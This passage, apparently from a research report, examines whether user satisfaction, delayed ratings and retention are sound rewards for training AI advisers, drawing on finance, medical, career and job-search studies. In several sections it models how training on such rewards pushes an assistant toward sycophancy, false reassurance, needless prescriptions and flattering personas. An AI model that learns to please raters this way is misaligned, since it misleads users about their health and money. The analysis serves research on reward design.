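| In international funds | 10% | 32% |
| In cash and money market funds | 22% | 1% |
| Yearly fund expenses | 0.19% | 0.09% |

The service also charged a fee of up to 0.30% a year, which is more than the saving in fund expenses. Risk-adjusted performance still improved, mainly because the portfolios became less risky. The algorithm made the trades itself, so the new portfolios are hard to attribute to anything else. The longer-run benefit is less certain, since the data cover at most three years after investors joined.

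People with the most to gain, such as those with high fund expenses and little international diversification, were the most likely to join and the least likely to quit. This is the best evidence here for using retention as a measure of good advice, because the clients who stayed tended to be those the service helped. But wealthier clients, who paid lower fees and had a dedicated adviser, also stayed longer, so retention reflected price and service as well as portfolio quality.

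In the month the service took over their portfolios, clients logged in on about five more days than before. Nearly three years later, they logged in on about 1.5 fewer days a month than before the service took over, although they used the mobile app more, mostly to check their balance quickly. A company that treated frequent log-ins as a sign of satisfaction would have rated the service highest when clients were still deciding whether to trust it.

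An Indian brokerage offered a tool that left more of the decisions to its clients. D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2018), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising*, studied people who used it from July 2015. The tool analysed a client's shares, proposed a better-balanced portfolio, and could place all the trades with one click.

Clients who had owned only one or two stocks roughly doubled the number they held, and their returns improved. Clients who already held more than ten traded more, with no detectable improvement in returns. Across all users, monthly trading fees rose by about 15%, and people logged in on one more day a month. The brokerage could see both increases as success, but a tool trained to raise either one would have learned to serve the clients who benefited least.

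The tool also reduced the *disposition effect*, people's tendency to sell investments that have gained value more readily than those that have lost it. D'Acunto and colleagues measured it as

share of gains realised − share of losses realised

An investor who sells two of her ten shares in profit and one of her ten shares at a loss scores 20% − 10% = 10 percentage points. The average client scored about 2 points before using the tool and about 0.6 points, or 30%, less afterwards. Some of this drop may be mechanical, because the tool recommended trades without regard to whether a share was in profit.

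The disposition effect is to be expected in people who measure losses from the price they paid, as the client does when she still thinks of her fund as $200,000. They would probably give low immediate ratings to advice to sell a losing share, even when selling is right. The tool made such sales easier by bundling them with other trades, so clients didn't have to approve each loss separately. An assistant that recommends one sale at a time would probably meet more resistance.

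Clients chose when to use the tool, so some might have been about to change their habits anyway. To address this, D'Acunto and colleagues looked at days when the brokerage's staff phoned clients to promote the tool. They compared clients who answered and used it during the call with clients who didn't pick up. The disposition effect fell in this comparison too, but portfolio risk no longer appeared to fall. This comparison isn't fully random either, because the first group excluded clients who answered but declined the tool.

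Giving users control can also undo the benefit. *New research analyzes investor reaction to robo-advisors* (2021) describes a study by Ge, Zheng and colleagues using data from a leading peer-to-peer lending company, where individuals lend to borrowers online. Users increased or reduced their use of the robo-adviser in response to its recent results, and these adjustments often led to worse performance.

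If these users had learned from results the way Greig and colleagues' model assumes, acting on what they learned shouldn't have made them do worse on average, so they were probably giving recent results too much weight. Asking for a delayed rating after a bad month would invite the same overreaction.

The study also found that people who had more defaults on loans they chose themselves were less likely to adopt the robo-adviser, whereas at Vanguard, those with the most to gain were more likely to join. The products and clients differ too much to say why, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that the people who choose an adviser, or stay with one, are always those it helps most.

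### Ratings of language-model advisers

Robo-adviser studies mostly record what clients did. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that measured both how people rated an adviser and how good their decisions were. They analysed 60 participants, each of whom played an investor described in a short text, such as a cautious person who wants regular dividends. The adviser, built on the small language model Llama-3.1 8B, first asked about the investor's preferences, then discussed four stocks one at a time. Participants ranked the stocks and rated the adviser on seven-point scales.

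A financial expert had scored how well each stock suited each investor. Takayanagi and colleagues compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and 0 on average for random ones. With four stocks and no ties, swapping two adjacent stocks lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8. The expert's scores didn't depend on later share prices, so market luck couldn't affect the measure.

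Half the participants tried one adviser that used the preferences it had collected and another that ignored them. The other half tried two advisers that both used the preferences but had different personalities. One was extroverted and agreeable, and the other was conscientious and more reserved.

| Adviser | Match with the expert | Satisfaction | Willingness to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored preferences | 0.11 | 5.35 | 5.31 |
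| Used preferences | 0.31 | 5.69 | 5.48 |
| Extroverted | 0.12 | 5.58 | 5.46 |
| Conscientious | 0.26 | 5.27 | 4.89 |

Using the client's preferences helped only when the adviser had captured more than half of them correctly. The match with the expert then rose to 0.48. Otherwise it was −0.23, so participants tended to favour unsuitable stocks. Yet satisfaction with the two advisers in this half of the study didn't differ reliably, although participants noticed that the better one provided more of the information they needed.

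In the personality comparison, participants were more willing to use the extroverted adviser than the conscientious one (p = .005), although their decisions matched the expert's less closely after talking to it. The extroverted adviser used more positive language and tended to pass over serious drawbacks, while the conscientious adviser was more balanced. Takayanagi and colleagues say in the abstract that satisfaction was also higher with the extroverted adviser, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = .179). They don't report a significant difference in decision quality between the two either. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that people preferred the extroverted adviser, but weaker evidence that it led them to worse decisions.

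Training could magnify even this modest preference. Suppose a company converts willingness to use the adviser to a 0–1 scale and uses it as the reward. The gap between the personalities is then about 0.10. If a model starts equally likely to adopt either personality, the amplification formula with a drift penalty of β = 0.05 predicts that it will be extroverted about 87% of the time. With satisfaction as the reward, the formula predicts about 74%, even though the gap in satisfaction may be just noise.

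Participants were acting out someone else's goals with no money at stake, and larger models may collect preferences more accurately. Participants also gave all their ratings immediately. A follow-up could show them the expert's ranking and ask them to rate the adviser again. Since the ranking doesn't depend on later market performance, any change in their scores would reflect what they had learned about the advice, not whether the stocks had gone up.

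## Medical advice: satisfaction scores, health outcomes and decision regret

Patients have rated their doctors for decades, and payments often depend on the ratings. According to slides from UCLA, patient surveys made up 30% of the score used to set US hospitals' performance payments in the 2014 fiscal year. Health plans also use surveys to set doctors' pay. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) cites earlier research in which doctors whose pay depended more on satisfaction were more likely to order advanced scans for acute low back pain, which often bring little benefit. This incentive is close to the one RLHF gives a model, except that doctors also have training and professional duties that push against it.

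### Satisfied patients and the risk of death

Fenton and colleagues used a national survey in which Americans are interviewed repeatedly over two years. For 51,946 adults who had seen a clinician in the past year, they combined five answers into one satisfaction score. Four answers were about how often doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time, and the fifth was a rating of all the person's care from 0 to 10. The score therefore measures satisfaction with a year of care rather than with a single piece of advice.

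They then compared the most satisfied quarter of patients with the least satisfied, adjusting for age, income, insurance, illness and earlier use of care.

| Later outcome | Most satisfied quarter compared with least satisfied |
|---|---|
| Odds of an emergency department visit | 8% lower (borderline) |
| Odds of a hospital admission | 12% higher |
| Total health spending | 8.8% higher |
| Spending on prescription drugs | 9.1% higher |
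| Risk of death | 26% higher |

The last row comes from 36,428 people followed for 3.9 years on average, of whom 1,396 died. Fenton and colleagues suggest that doctors please patients by agreeing to their requests for tests and drugs they don't need, and that some of this extra care does harm.

The data support this explanation only weakly. Before adjustment, the most satisfied quarter of patients spent 1.8% more than the least satisfied, so most of the spending gap depends on the adjustments being right. The two middle quarters had no reliably higher risk of death than the least satisfied quarter, although if pleasing patients caused harm, we might expect the risk to rise steadily with satisfaction. The plausible range for the 26% figure is also wide, from 5% to 53%.

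Illness is the obvious alternative explanation, since very sick people may depend on and like their doctors, and also die sooner. But when Fenton and colleagues excluded people in poor health or with several chronic diseases, the extra risk of death rose to 44%. In the slides from UCLA, critics object that the estimate implies good care experiences are more dangerous than major chronic conditions. They also point out that more than half of the deaths came over two years after the survey, and that more than half of the most satisfied patients reported worse experiences a year later.

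Much of the same team responded with a larger study, *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019), which followed 92,952 people and counted only deaths within the two years of the survey. After adjusting for age, income and similar factors, they found no link between satisfaction and death. When they also adjusted for how healthy people said they were, the most satisfied quarter had 57% higher odds of dying. The figure was 59% after they further adjusted for smoking, chronic disease and use of care, and the link held only for women.

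A link between satisfaction and mortality that appears only after adjusting for self-reported health may come from how people answer surveys. Suppose a cheerful woman whose true health is 60 out of 100 reports 70 and also praises her doctor. The adjustment compares her with a less cheerful woman who reports 70 and whose true health is 70. The satisfied woman is then more likely to die than her reported health predicts, regardless of what her doctor did. Jerant and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they also suspect that characteristics of the satisfied women, not only their care, contribute to the link. They note that in most studies comparing the effects of patient and clinician characteristics on satisfaction scores, patient characteristics contributed more.

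The mortality studies are thus poor evidence that pleasing care kills people. They do show that a satisfied patient isn't necessarily a well-treated one.

### Antibiotics and five-star ratings

Antibiotics don't work on viruses, so a doctor who prescribes them for a cold or similar infection is usually giving poor care. Kathryn Martinez and colleagues studied 8,437 telemedicine appointments for respiratory infections between 2013 and 2016, after which patients rated the doctor from zero to five stars. Advisory Board's *Give me antibiotics—or else* (2018) reports that 66% of patients got antibiotics, and that getting them was more strongly associated with satisfaction than any characteristic of the patient or doctor.

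*Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* (Kambam, Salehian and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison at a company that trains its clinicians to explain why antibiotics won't help. The study included only upper respiratory infections and bronchitis, and excluded patients with another condition that might call for antibiotics. Of 47,695 rated visits, 14.8% ended with an antibiotic.

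| What the patient received | Five-star ratings, Martinez and colleagues | Five-star ratings, Kambam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | 90% | 97.7% |
| Another drug, such as a cough medicine | 86% | 95.6% |
| No prescription | 72% | 92.4% |

The satisfaction gap between patients prescribed an antibiotic and those prescribed nothing shrank from 18 points to about 5. Training in communication may explain part of this, but the later study also covered a narrower set of illnesses and a period when more kinds of people used telemedicine. Kambam and colleagues doubt that differences this small mean much when nearly everyone gives five stars.

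These differences in ratings may not matter to a doctor's reputation, but they could matter to a model trained on them. We applied the amplification formula to the mix of prescriptions in the later study, with the share of five-star ratings as the reward and a drift penalty of β = 0.05. Antibiotics rise from 15% of visits to 23%, and visits without a prescription fall from 23% to 13%. With the older ratings and the same starting mix, antibiotics rise to 34% and visits without a prescription fall to about 1%. The calculation assumes that the prescriptions caused the differences in ratings. Kambam and colleagues adjusted for diagnosis, age, season and clinician, and still found that the odds of a five-star rating were 2.6 times as high after an antibiotic, but they couldn't adjust for how ill patients felt.

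In both studies, most of the gain came with any prescription at all. Cough medicine accounted for 14 of the 18 extra points in the first study and about 3 of the 5 in the second. An assistant trained on these ratings would learn to recommend something, which is harmless if it is a nasal spray but less so if it is a scan or a supplement.

*Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?* covered outpatients with acute coughs in several countries, 95% of whom were satisfied. Patients who got antibiotics were no more satisfied than those who didn't, except among those who had hoped for them. In that group, patients who didn't get antibiotics had 0.39 times the odds of being satisfied. Prescribing was far more strongly associated with clinicians believing that a patient wanted antibiotics (an odds ratio of 12) than with the patient hoping for them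 (2.5). A chatbot that infers what a user wants to hear from her wording could similarly base its advice on a wish she may not have.

The review *Antibiotic use for acute respiratory tract infections (ARTI) in primary care* reports that patients are less satisfied with practices that prescribe few antibiotics, but that information and reassurance are also associated with high satisfaction. Explanation takes time, however, and according to Advisory Board, doctors in a related study saved 20 seconds per appointment by prescribing. A chatbot has no other patients waiting, so saving time is a weaker reason for it to skip the explanation.

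### Why studies of hospitals look more favourable

*A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience* (Doyle, Lennox and Bell, 2013) reached a much more positive conclusion than Fenton and colleagues did. Across 55 studies, better patient experience generally went with safer, more effective care. The associations held for both measured and self-rated health, for taking medicines as directed, and for use of screening and immunisation. Evidence on technical quality and adverse events was more limited.

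King, Ainley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 30 studies, all from hospital care, in *Evidence on the links between patient experience and safety*. Seven studies found a consistent positive association between experience and safety, six found none and seventeen had mixed results. No study found that worse experience was associated with better safety, which counts against the idea that pleasing patients routinely endangers them. But none was a randomised trial, and King and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low. They work for a charity that provides patient surveys, and their statement that improvements in experience and safety can reinforce each other goes further than associations can support.

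They suspect that overall satisfaction is too blunt a measure and that specific questions would track safety better. All six studies that found no association used overall satisfaction, but so did five of the seven that found a consistent one. *Towards a Quality Care Climate Perspective* (Addo, Mykletun and Olsen, 2026), a broader review of 220 hospital studies, also reports mostly positive links. However, it counts patients' satisfaction among the outcomes, so some of those links are only between one opinion and another.

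Some of the favourable associations probably exist because health outcomes affect satisfaction. In one study that King and colleagues include, patients who suffered an adverse event in hospital rated their care lower. Those ratings came after the harm, so they are useful for detecting it, even if outcome bias leads some patients to blame staff for bad luck.

Comparisons between hospitals and comparisons between treatments can also give opposite answers and both be correct. For example, one clinic treating colds might listen well and give antibiotics to 10% of patients, with five stars from 95% of those patients and 90% of the rest. Another might be rushed and give antibiotics to 60%, with five stars from 85% of those patients and 70% of the rest. Overall, the first clinic gets five stars from 90.5% of patients and the second from 79%, so the clinic that prescribes more carefully gets higher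 ratings even though antibiotics raise ratings within each clinic.

RLHF mostly compares different replies to the same prompt, so the model learns the pattern found within clinics. The reassuring hospital studies are therefore less relevant to training a chatbot than they seem. They might help a company choose between two finished assistants, but only if the two had similar users.

### What a regret score measures

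Medicine also has a standard way to ask about a decision long afterwards, the Decision Regret Scale, which Jamie Brehaut and colleagues published in 2003. It has five statements about a past choice, each answered on a five-step scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". For example, a man whose prostate operation removed his cancer but left him with sexual problems could use it to rate his decision to have the operation.

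| Statement, in short | His answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| It was the right decision | Agree | 2 |
| I regret the choice | Disagree | 2 |
| I would choose the same again | Agree | 2 |
| The choice did me a lot of harm | Agree | 4 |
| The decision was wise | Agree | 2 |

For the three favourable statements, "strongly agree" earns 1 point and "strongly disagree" earns 5. The other two run the opposite way. The final score is

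25 × (average points − 1)

which runs from 0 for no regret to 100. His average is 2.4, so he scores 35. Had he disagreed that the operation harmed him, he would have scored 25, which some researchers use as the line above which regret counts as substantial. One honest answer about a side effect puts him over it, although he says he doesn't regret the operation and would have it again.

The items measure different things. In the first and last, the patient judges the decision. In the second he reports how much he regrets it, in the third whether he would choose the same again, and in the fourth how it turned out. No item covers what he knew at the time. For training, the separate answers would be more useful than the total.

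In two long-term studies of prostate cancer, about one in seven men regretted their treatment decision. Christopher Wallis and colleagues (2022) followed 2,072 American men for five years after treatment for cancer that hadn't spread. About 13% had regrets: 16% after surgery, 11% after radiotherapy and 7% under active surveillance, in which doctors monitor the tumour and treat it only if it grows. Richard Hoffman and colleagues (2017) surveyed 934 survivors fifteen years after diagnosis, and 14.6% had regrets: 15.0% after surgery, 16.6% after radiotherapy and 8.2% after conservative management. The studies surveyed different men, diagnosed in different decades, so the figures can't show whether any individual's regret grew or faded.

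Unmet expectations had the strongest association with regret in the five-year study. Men whose side effects were much worse than expected had almost six times the odds of regret, and men who found the treatment much less effective than expected had more than five times the odds. Sexual problems were the only measured loss of function that predicted regret. Men who were more involved in the decision tended to have less regret, but this association was much weaker. In the fifteen-year study, men who felt they had made an informed choice had roughly half the odds of regret. Regretful men may misremember what they expected or how well informed they were, so these associations probably overstate the effect of poor preparation.

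Low regret would be a dangerous reward on its own. If a reward model learned only the five-year averages, surveillance would score 9 points higher than surgery, and at β = 0.05 training would multiply the odds of recommending surveillance about sixfold. But men under surveillance usually had less threatening tumours to begin with, and the averages leave out men who died because they waited too long.

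### Confident users and correct decisions

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Andrew Bean and colleagues tested whether chatbots help the public make medical decisions. They gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

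When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3% on average. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Users often left out important details and didn't always pick out the right suggestion from the model's answers. Newer models know more medicine than these 2024 ones, but lack of knowledge wasn't the main obstacle. A developer who rewards only the accuracy of the text would miss cases where users read accurate text and still make the wrong decision.

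Users' approval doesn't reliably show whether medical advice is accurate. Shruthi Shekar and colleagues (2025) had 300 people without medical training rate doctors' and a language model's answers to health questions. Physicians had sorted the model's answers by accuracy. Participants couldn't reliably tell the sources apart, and they rated the inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. The AI answers came from an old model, which if anything makes the result more worrying, because newer models write more persuasively.

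Surveys of people who use AI for health advice can measure their confidence but don't check whether the advice was correct. The research organisation West Health and the pollster Gallup surveyed 5,660 US adults in late 2025. *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (West Health, 2026) reports that among people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, 46% felt more confident talking with a doctor or other provider, 22% thought it had helped them spot problems earlier and 19% thought it had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures. Only 4% strongly trusted its accuracy, and 11% had received advice they believed was unsafe.

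Another 14% had not seen a provider they otherwise would have seen. West Health estimates that this is roughly 14 million Americans, but it also says that about 66 million have ever used AI for health, and 14% of 66 million is about 9 million. Both numbers are large, but neither measures how many of the skipped visits were unnecessary. A user who avoided a pointless appointment would give the same survey answer as one who ignored the first sign of a tumour, and for some months both would be pleased. The answers also cover more than chatbots. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese's account of the survey for Gallup, reports that 55% of these users had relied on AI built into web search.

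### Which medical signals could train an assistant

False reassurance can get a higher average rating than careful advice, even when every user eventually learns whether their symptom was serious. Suppose 1,000 users describe a symptom that is serious in 20 of them. One assistant tells all of them not to worry. The 980 users without a serious illness give it five stars, and the other 20 later give it one star, for an average of 4.92. A more careful assistant sends 100 users to a doctor, including all 20 who are seriously ill. The 80 who saw a doctor but weren't seriously ill give it three stars and everyone else gives it five, for an average of 4.84.

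The reassuring assistant receives the higher satisfaction score even though it missed every serious case. If a missed illness counts as 100 units of harm and a needless visit as 1, reassurance causes 2 units of harm per user and careful advice causes 0.08. Star ratings don't reflect this difference because a user can take off at most four stars, however serious the harm.

Medical signals therefore differ a good deal in what they would teach.

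| Signal used as a reward | What a model would probably learn |
|---|---|
| Stars straight after the answer | To offer a treatment or a test when waiting is better |
| The user's confidence | To reassure, whether or not reassurance is justified |
| Fewer visits to doctors | To talk people out of care, including care they need |
| Total regret score | To avoid treatments with visible side effects |
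| Whether the user understood the answer | To explain better, provided something else checks accuracy |
| Whether side effects matched the forecast | To give honest forecasts |
| Whether the user chose the right level of care | To ask for missing details and make the next step plain |

Patients are the best judges of whether an explanation was clear, as the UCLA slides argue, so it is reasonable to ask them whether they understood. An assistant's forecasts should be penalized for being too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. Otherwise, the assistant could avoid penalties by predicting that every patient will be very unhappy.

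The last signal is the most promising because it concerns the decision and doesn't depend on how one patient's illness turned out. It requires clinicians to judge the cases, which is practical on a small scale. In *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025), seven medical professionals compared different models' answers to everyday health questions. For training, though, clinicians would have to see what the user decided after reading the answer, and a chat transcript often ends before that.

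## Career advice: long delays and untested alternatives

Clinicians who read a case can often agree on whether the patient should have seen a doctor, but nobody can settle in the same way whether an accountant should have left a secure job for a start-up. The effects on her pay and skills take years to appear, and by then a recession or a new manager may have mattered more than the advice. She also takes only one path, so she never finds out how the other would have turned out.

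### The job nobody sees

The value of advice to leave, compared with advice to stay, is

how her life goes if she leaves − how it goes if she stays

The accountant experiences only the option she chose and has to imagine the job she declined. She can't look up how that job would have turned out, as an investor can look up the price of a share she has sold. Even if she hears that the start-up failed, she doesn't learn whether working there would have taught her something that led to a better job elsewhere. Her delayed rating therefore depends partly on a guess.

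Collecting ratings from many users doesn't solve this, because people who leave their jobs differ from people who stay. Suppose 100 users ask whether to leave. Half have a good offer and sensibly leave, while the other half have nothing lined up and sensibly stay. The scores are their satisfaction with life two years later, out of ten.

| Users | Score if they leave | Score if they stay | What they do |
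|---|---|---|---|
| 50 with a good offer | 8 | 6 | Leave |
| 50 without an offer | 3 | 6 | Stay |

The company sees an average of 8 among leavers and 6 among stayers, so leaving appears to add two points. If the assistant learned from this to tell everyone to leave, and everyone did, the overall average would fall from 7 to 5.5.

The company could discover the mistake by choosing at random which users to advise to leave. If every user followed the advice, those who left would average 5.5 points and those who stayed would average 6. But if the assistant then told everyone to stay, each user with a good offer would score two points lower than if they had left. To advise well, the assistant would have to compare people in similar positions, and careers vary so much that groups of similar people are small.

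### What people did after talking to a chatbot

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran a trial that randomised people's conversations rather than their decisions (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). The researchers recruited 2,302 UK adults, who each chose health, careers or relationships and answered questions about their situation. Most then discussed a problem in that area with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Versions of the chatbot differed in how much their instructions stressed safety, how specific their advice was meant to be, and whether they had access to the person's details. A control group talked to the chatbot about a hobby or interest. About 95% of participants returned for a follow-up two to three weeks later.

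At the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the control group, which received suggestions about hobbies, 59.5% said the same. Giving the model personal details raised the rate among those who had discussed a personal problem from 73.6% to 77.7%. The other two variations made no reliable difference.

People who discussed careers were less likely to follow the advice (64.8%) than people who discussed health (73.0%). The rate for relationships was 70.5%, which didn't differ reliably from either. All three figures are below the overall 75.6%, so they probably come from a different count, and the gap between topics is more informative than the levels. One plausible reason for the gap is that finding a new job usually takes longer than three weeks, while someone can start walking after dinner on the day of the conversation.

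Participants weren't noticeably more cautious when more was at stake. More than 60% followed advice that a language model had graded as high-stakes, based on how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming it was. But these figures are self-reported, and someone told to change careers might say she followed the advice after only updating her CV.

The trial found no lasting benefit to well-being from discussing a personal problem rather than a hobby. Luettgau and colleagues combined several questionnaires on health, mood and well-being into one score. Immediately after the conversation, the change in this score was 0.09 lower in the advice groups than in the control group (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03). By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to −0.02 and could easily have been due to chance.

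Accounts of the short-term effect seem to conflict. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* quotes the paper's discussion as saying that conversations "temporarily boosted well-being", but Luettgau and colleagues write in the abstract of the November 2025 version that personal advice temporarily reduced it. The reduction is relative to the control group, who felt better after chatting about their hobbies. The estimate therefore shows that talking about a problem was worse for people's mood than talking about a hobby, but not that it left them feeling worse than before.

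Participants also rated the advice right after the conversation, and two of these ratings predicted whether they would follow it. Each extra point on intention to follow was associated with nearly double the odds of following the advice, and each extra point on how surprising it was with about 14% higher odds. Ratings of how concrete, safe or valuable the advice was didn't reliably improve the prediction. They could still matter, because people who found the advice valuable may have said they intended to follow it, in which case the intention rating would already reflect the advice's perceived value.

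Users can forecast their own behaviour fairly well, but this analysis didn't address whether they can forecast the benefit. Rewarding an assistant when users say they intend to follow its advice would teach it to give advice that people act on. In this trial, most people acted on the advice but didn't end up measurably better off than those who had talked about hobbies. Such a reward could also encourage sycophancy, since flattery by the chatbot was associated with more advice-following in an exploratory analysis.

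The follow-up asked people whether the advice had made them feel better, which is close to a delayed rating. Those who had followed the advice answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't. The gap was almost the same in the control group (0.98 points) as among people advised on personal problems (1.00). People who report following advice may be more motivated in general, or may think the researchers want to hear that it helped. A company that trained on answers to this question might mostly reward suggestions that are easy to carry out.

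The trial compared career advice from a chatbot with a pleasant chat about a hobby, which may itself do some good, so a benefit from the advice would be harder to detect. The trial can't show whether a chatbot's career advice is better than a friend's or than none at all. The follow-up also came too early to show how most career changes turned out.

A single conversation also can't show how people's opinion of an adviser develops over a long job search. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Their views of its competence and usefulness depended more on repeated exposure than on whether it was personalised. If the same is true of career advice, a rating given after weeks of use will partly reflect familiarity with the assistant.

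### Letting a coin decide

Researchers can't order people to quit their jobs, but in *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2020) found people willing to let a coin toss influence the decision. In 2013 he launched a website where anyone struggling with a choice could toss a virtual coin. Heads usually meant making a change, and tails meant keeping things as they were for at least two months. Over about a year, the site recorded 22,511 usable tosses, 2,186 of them about quitting a job. Levitt surveyed participants two and six months later, and also surveyed a friend or relative if they had named one.

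The coin made the two groups alike at the start, so Levitt could estimate the effect of a change on the people it had swayed:

effect = (happiness after heads − happiness after tails) ÷ (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

People rated their own happiness on a ten-point scale. These are the six-month results for the decisions closest to career advice, with the totals for comparison.

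| Decision | Extra people who changed after heads | Estimated effect of changing | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All important decisions | 11 in 100 | +2.2 | 0.9 to 3.4 |
| Quit my job | 7 in 100 | +5.2 | 0.7 to 9.7 |
| Go back to school | 13 in 100 | 0.0 | −2.5 to 2.5 |
| Start my own business | 8 in 100 | +5.3 | −5.9 to 16.4 |
| All less important decisions | 30 in 100 | −0.1 | −0.5 to 0.3 |

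Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about life-changing choices. If they judged these choices well, those who were undecided should have been about equally happy whichever way the coin fell. In a 2020 press release, *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo*, he goes further, saying that "we would all be better off if we did more quitting" and advising anyone who can't decide to choose the change.

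The estimated 5.2-point gain in happiness from quitting a job is too uncertain to support that rule. It would take someone from 3 out of 10 to above 8. The estimate comes from a difference of about 0.36 points between everyone who got heads and everyone who got tails, divided by 0.07 because the coin changed so few decisions. Dividing by such a small number also magnifies errors, so if something other than quitting made the heads group seem 0.1 points happier, the estimate would rise by 1.4 points. The pooled result for important decisions is stronger, but it combines decisions about jobs with decisions about break-ups, children and quitting smoking.

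Missing answers could produce an error of that size. Levitt received 13,935 completed surveys at two months but 8,159 at six, partly because the study ended before 3,655 participants were due their second survey. Missing answers can bias the comparison if they are more common in one group or would have differed between the groups. For example, someone who quit because of the coin and now regrets it may be less willing to answer than someone who ignored the coin and stayed. Levitt considers strong bias in the happiness estimates unlikely, though he thinks the surveys probably overstate how often people obeyed the coin.

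The participants also selected themselves. They were mostly young, male and highly educated, recruited through media connected with Levitt's *Freakonomics* books, and willing to toss a coin over a life decision. They may have been people who put off obvious changes for too long. Levitt replies that such people should have become much happier within two months, whereas the estimated effect of important decisions at that point was small and uncertain. This reply is weaker for job changes, because two months may barely cover a notice period and the first weeks in a new job.

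The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that some undecided people wait too long, but it provides little evidence about people who are content at work or who couldn't live on their savings during a gap in pay. Six months is also too soon to tell whether a new job will improve someone's long-term prospects. For an assistant, the result is mainly a reason to be wary of training on immediate ratings. If fear of regret makes advice to stay more welcome, as regret theory suggests, training on those ratings would reinforce any excess caution users already have. Later surveys might correct this, especially if regrets over inaction outlast regrets over action.

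Levitt's data also suggest that even delayed ratings may be a poor guide to later happiness. At two months, he asked people whether they had made the correct decision. Their answers correlated at only 0.10 with their happiness at six months, while their happiness at two months correlated with it at 0.47. A low correlation is partly to be expected, because happiness depends on much besides one decision and these figures include trivial choices such as dyeing one's hair. But people whom the coin had pushed into an important change were already much more likely to call their decision correct at two months, before any clear gain in happiness had appeared. They may have foreseen the improvement or been justifying a choice they had just made.

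A chatbot company could run a similar experiment by varying which of two reasonable suggestions it gives to undecided users. Suppose the suggestion sways 7% of them, the better choice is worth one point of happiness, and answers have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, roughly what Levitt's figures imply. The groups' average happiness would then differ by 0.07 points, and the company would need about 20,000 survey answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a third of users answered, it would need 60,000 users in each group. A company with a general chatbot could recruit that many, but a specialised career service probably couldn't.

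### Jobs people like and jobs they can get

Job sites can observe one career outcome, whether an employer hires the applicant, within months. In *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) worked with the French public employment service to compare this outcome with what job seekers find attractive. They started with two algorithms. One matched vacancies to job seekers' stated criteria, such as occupation, pay and location. The other used past hires to predict which jobs a person was likely to get.

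The algorithms' rankings had almost nothing in common. On average, the vacancy that best fitted a person's criteria ranked 4,403rd for the chance of being hired, and the vacancy with the best chance ranked 2,027th for fit. Half of the vacancies chosen for fit offered less than a 2% chance of success per application, compared with 6% for those chosen for hiring prospects.

In a first experiment, 18,947 job seekers each received ten recommendations from one of these algorithms or from a mixture of the two, and rated the first two vacancies from 0 to 10. The list built from people's stated criteria received the lowest ratings, and an even mixture the highest. The mixture also raised the share of vacancies that people clicked on from 4.2% to about 4.8%. Immediate ratings were more useful here than the preferences people had stated in advance, perhaps because a search form leaves out much of what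 makes a job appealing, or because people dislike being shown jobs they have no hope of getting.

A second experiment, with 30,973 people, tested newer algorithms. One that was trained to predict applications drew about twice as many applications as the list based on stated criteria, but those applications were about half as likely to end in a hire as those prompted by two of the other algorithms. Hires were too rare, at 0.42 per thousand recommendations for the criteria-based list, to show reliably which algorithm led to the most jobs.

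A much larger French experiment could measure the effect on employment. In *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*, Behaghel, Gurgand and colleagues (2024) directed job seekers towards firms that were likely to recruit, randomising both sides of the market across about 800,000 job seekers and 40,000 establishments. Applications to recommended firms were 2.7 times as likely to succeed as applications to an average firm. But the rate at which people found short-term jobs rose by only 1%, because the recommendations prompted few extra applications. Accurate advice achieves little if people don't act on it, so a career assistant needs some measure of whether users find its suggestions worth pursuing.

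Bied and colleagues propose a way to combine appeal with hiring prospects. In their model, job seekers know their chance of being hired and apply when the expected gain exceeds the cost of applying and the pain of rejection. The value of showing someone a vacancy is then proportional to

p × [−ln(1 − a)]

where a is the chance that she applies after seeing it, and p is the chance that the employer hires her if she does. Suppose she has a 20% chance of applying for a glamorous job with a 2% chance of success, and a 10% chance of applying for a plainer one with a 6% chance. The glamorous job scores 0.0045 and the plainer one 0.0063. An assistant trained on applications would show her the glamorous job, although the plainer one is worth about 40% more to her.

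By this measure, the algorithm trained on applications still did well. One that also used hiring records and stated preferences did slightly better and came close to the best possible ranking. In this setting, training on what people chose to do left them only slightly worse off.

That conclusion depends on job seekers knowing which jobs would suit them, because the formula estimates a job's value from their willingness to apply. If a well-written advertisement makes a miserable job sound attractive, more people will apply and the job's score will rise. Hiring records don't correct this, since an employer who can't keep staff may hire almost anyone. The experiments measured ratings, clicks, applications and hires, but not how people fared after they started work.

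## Retention as a reward: evidence from recommender systems

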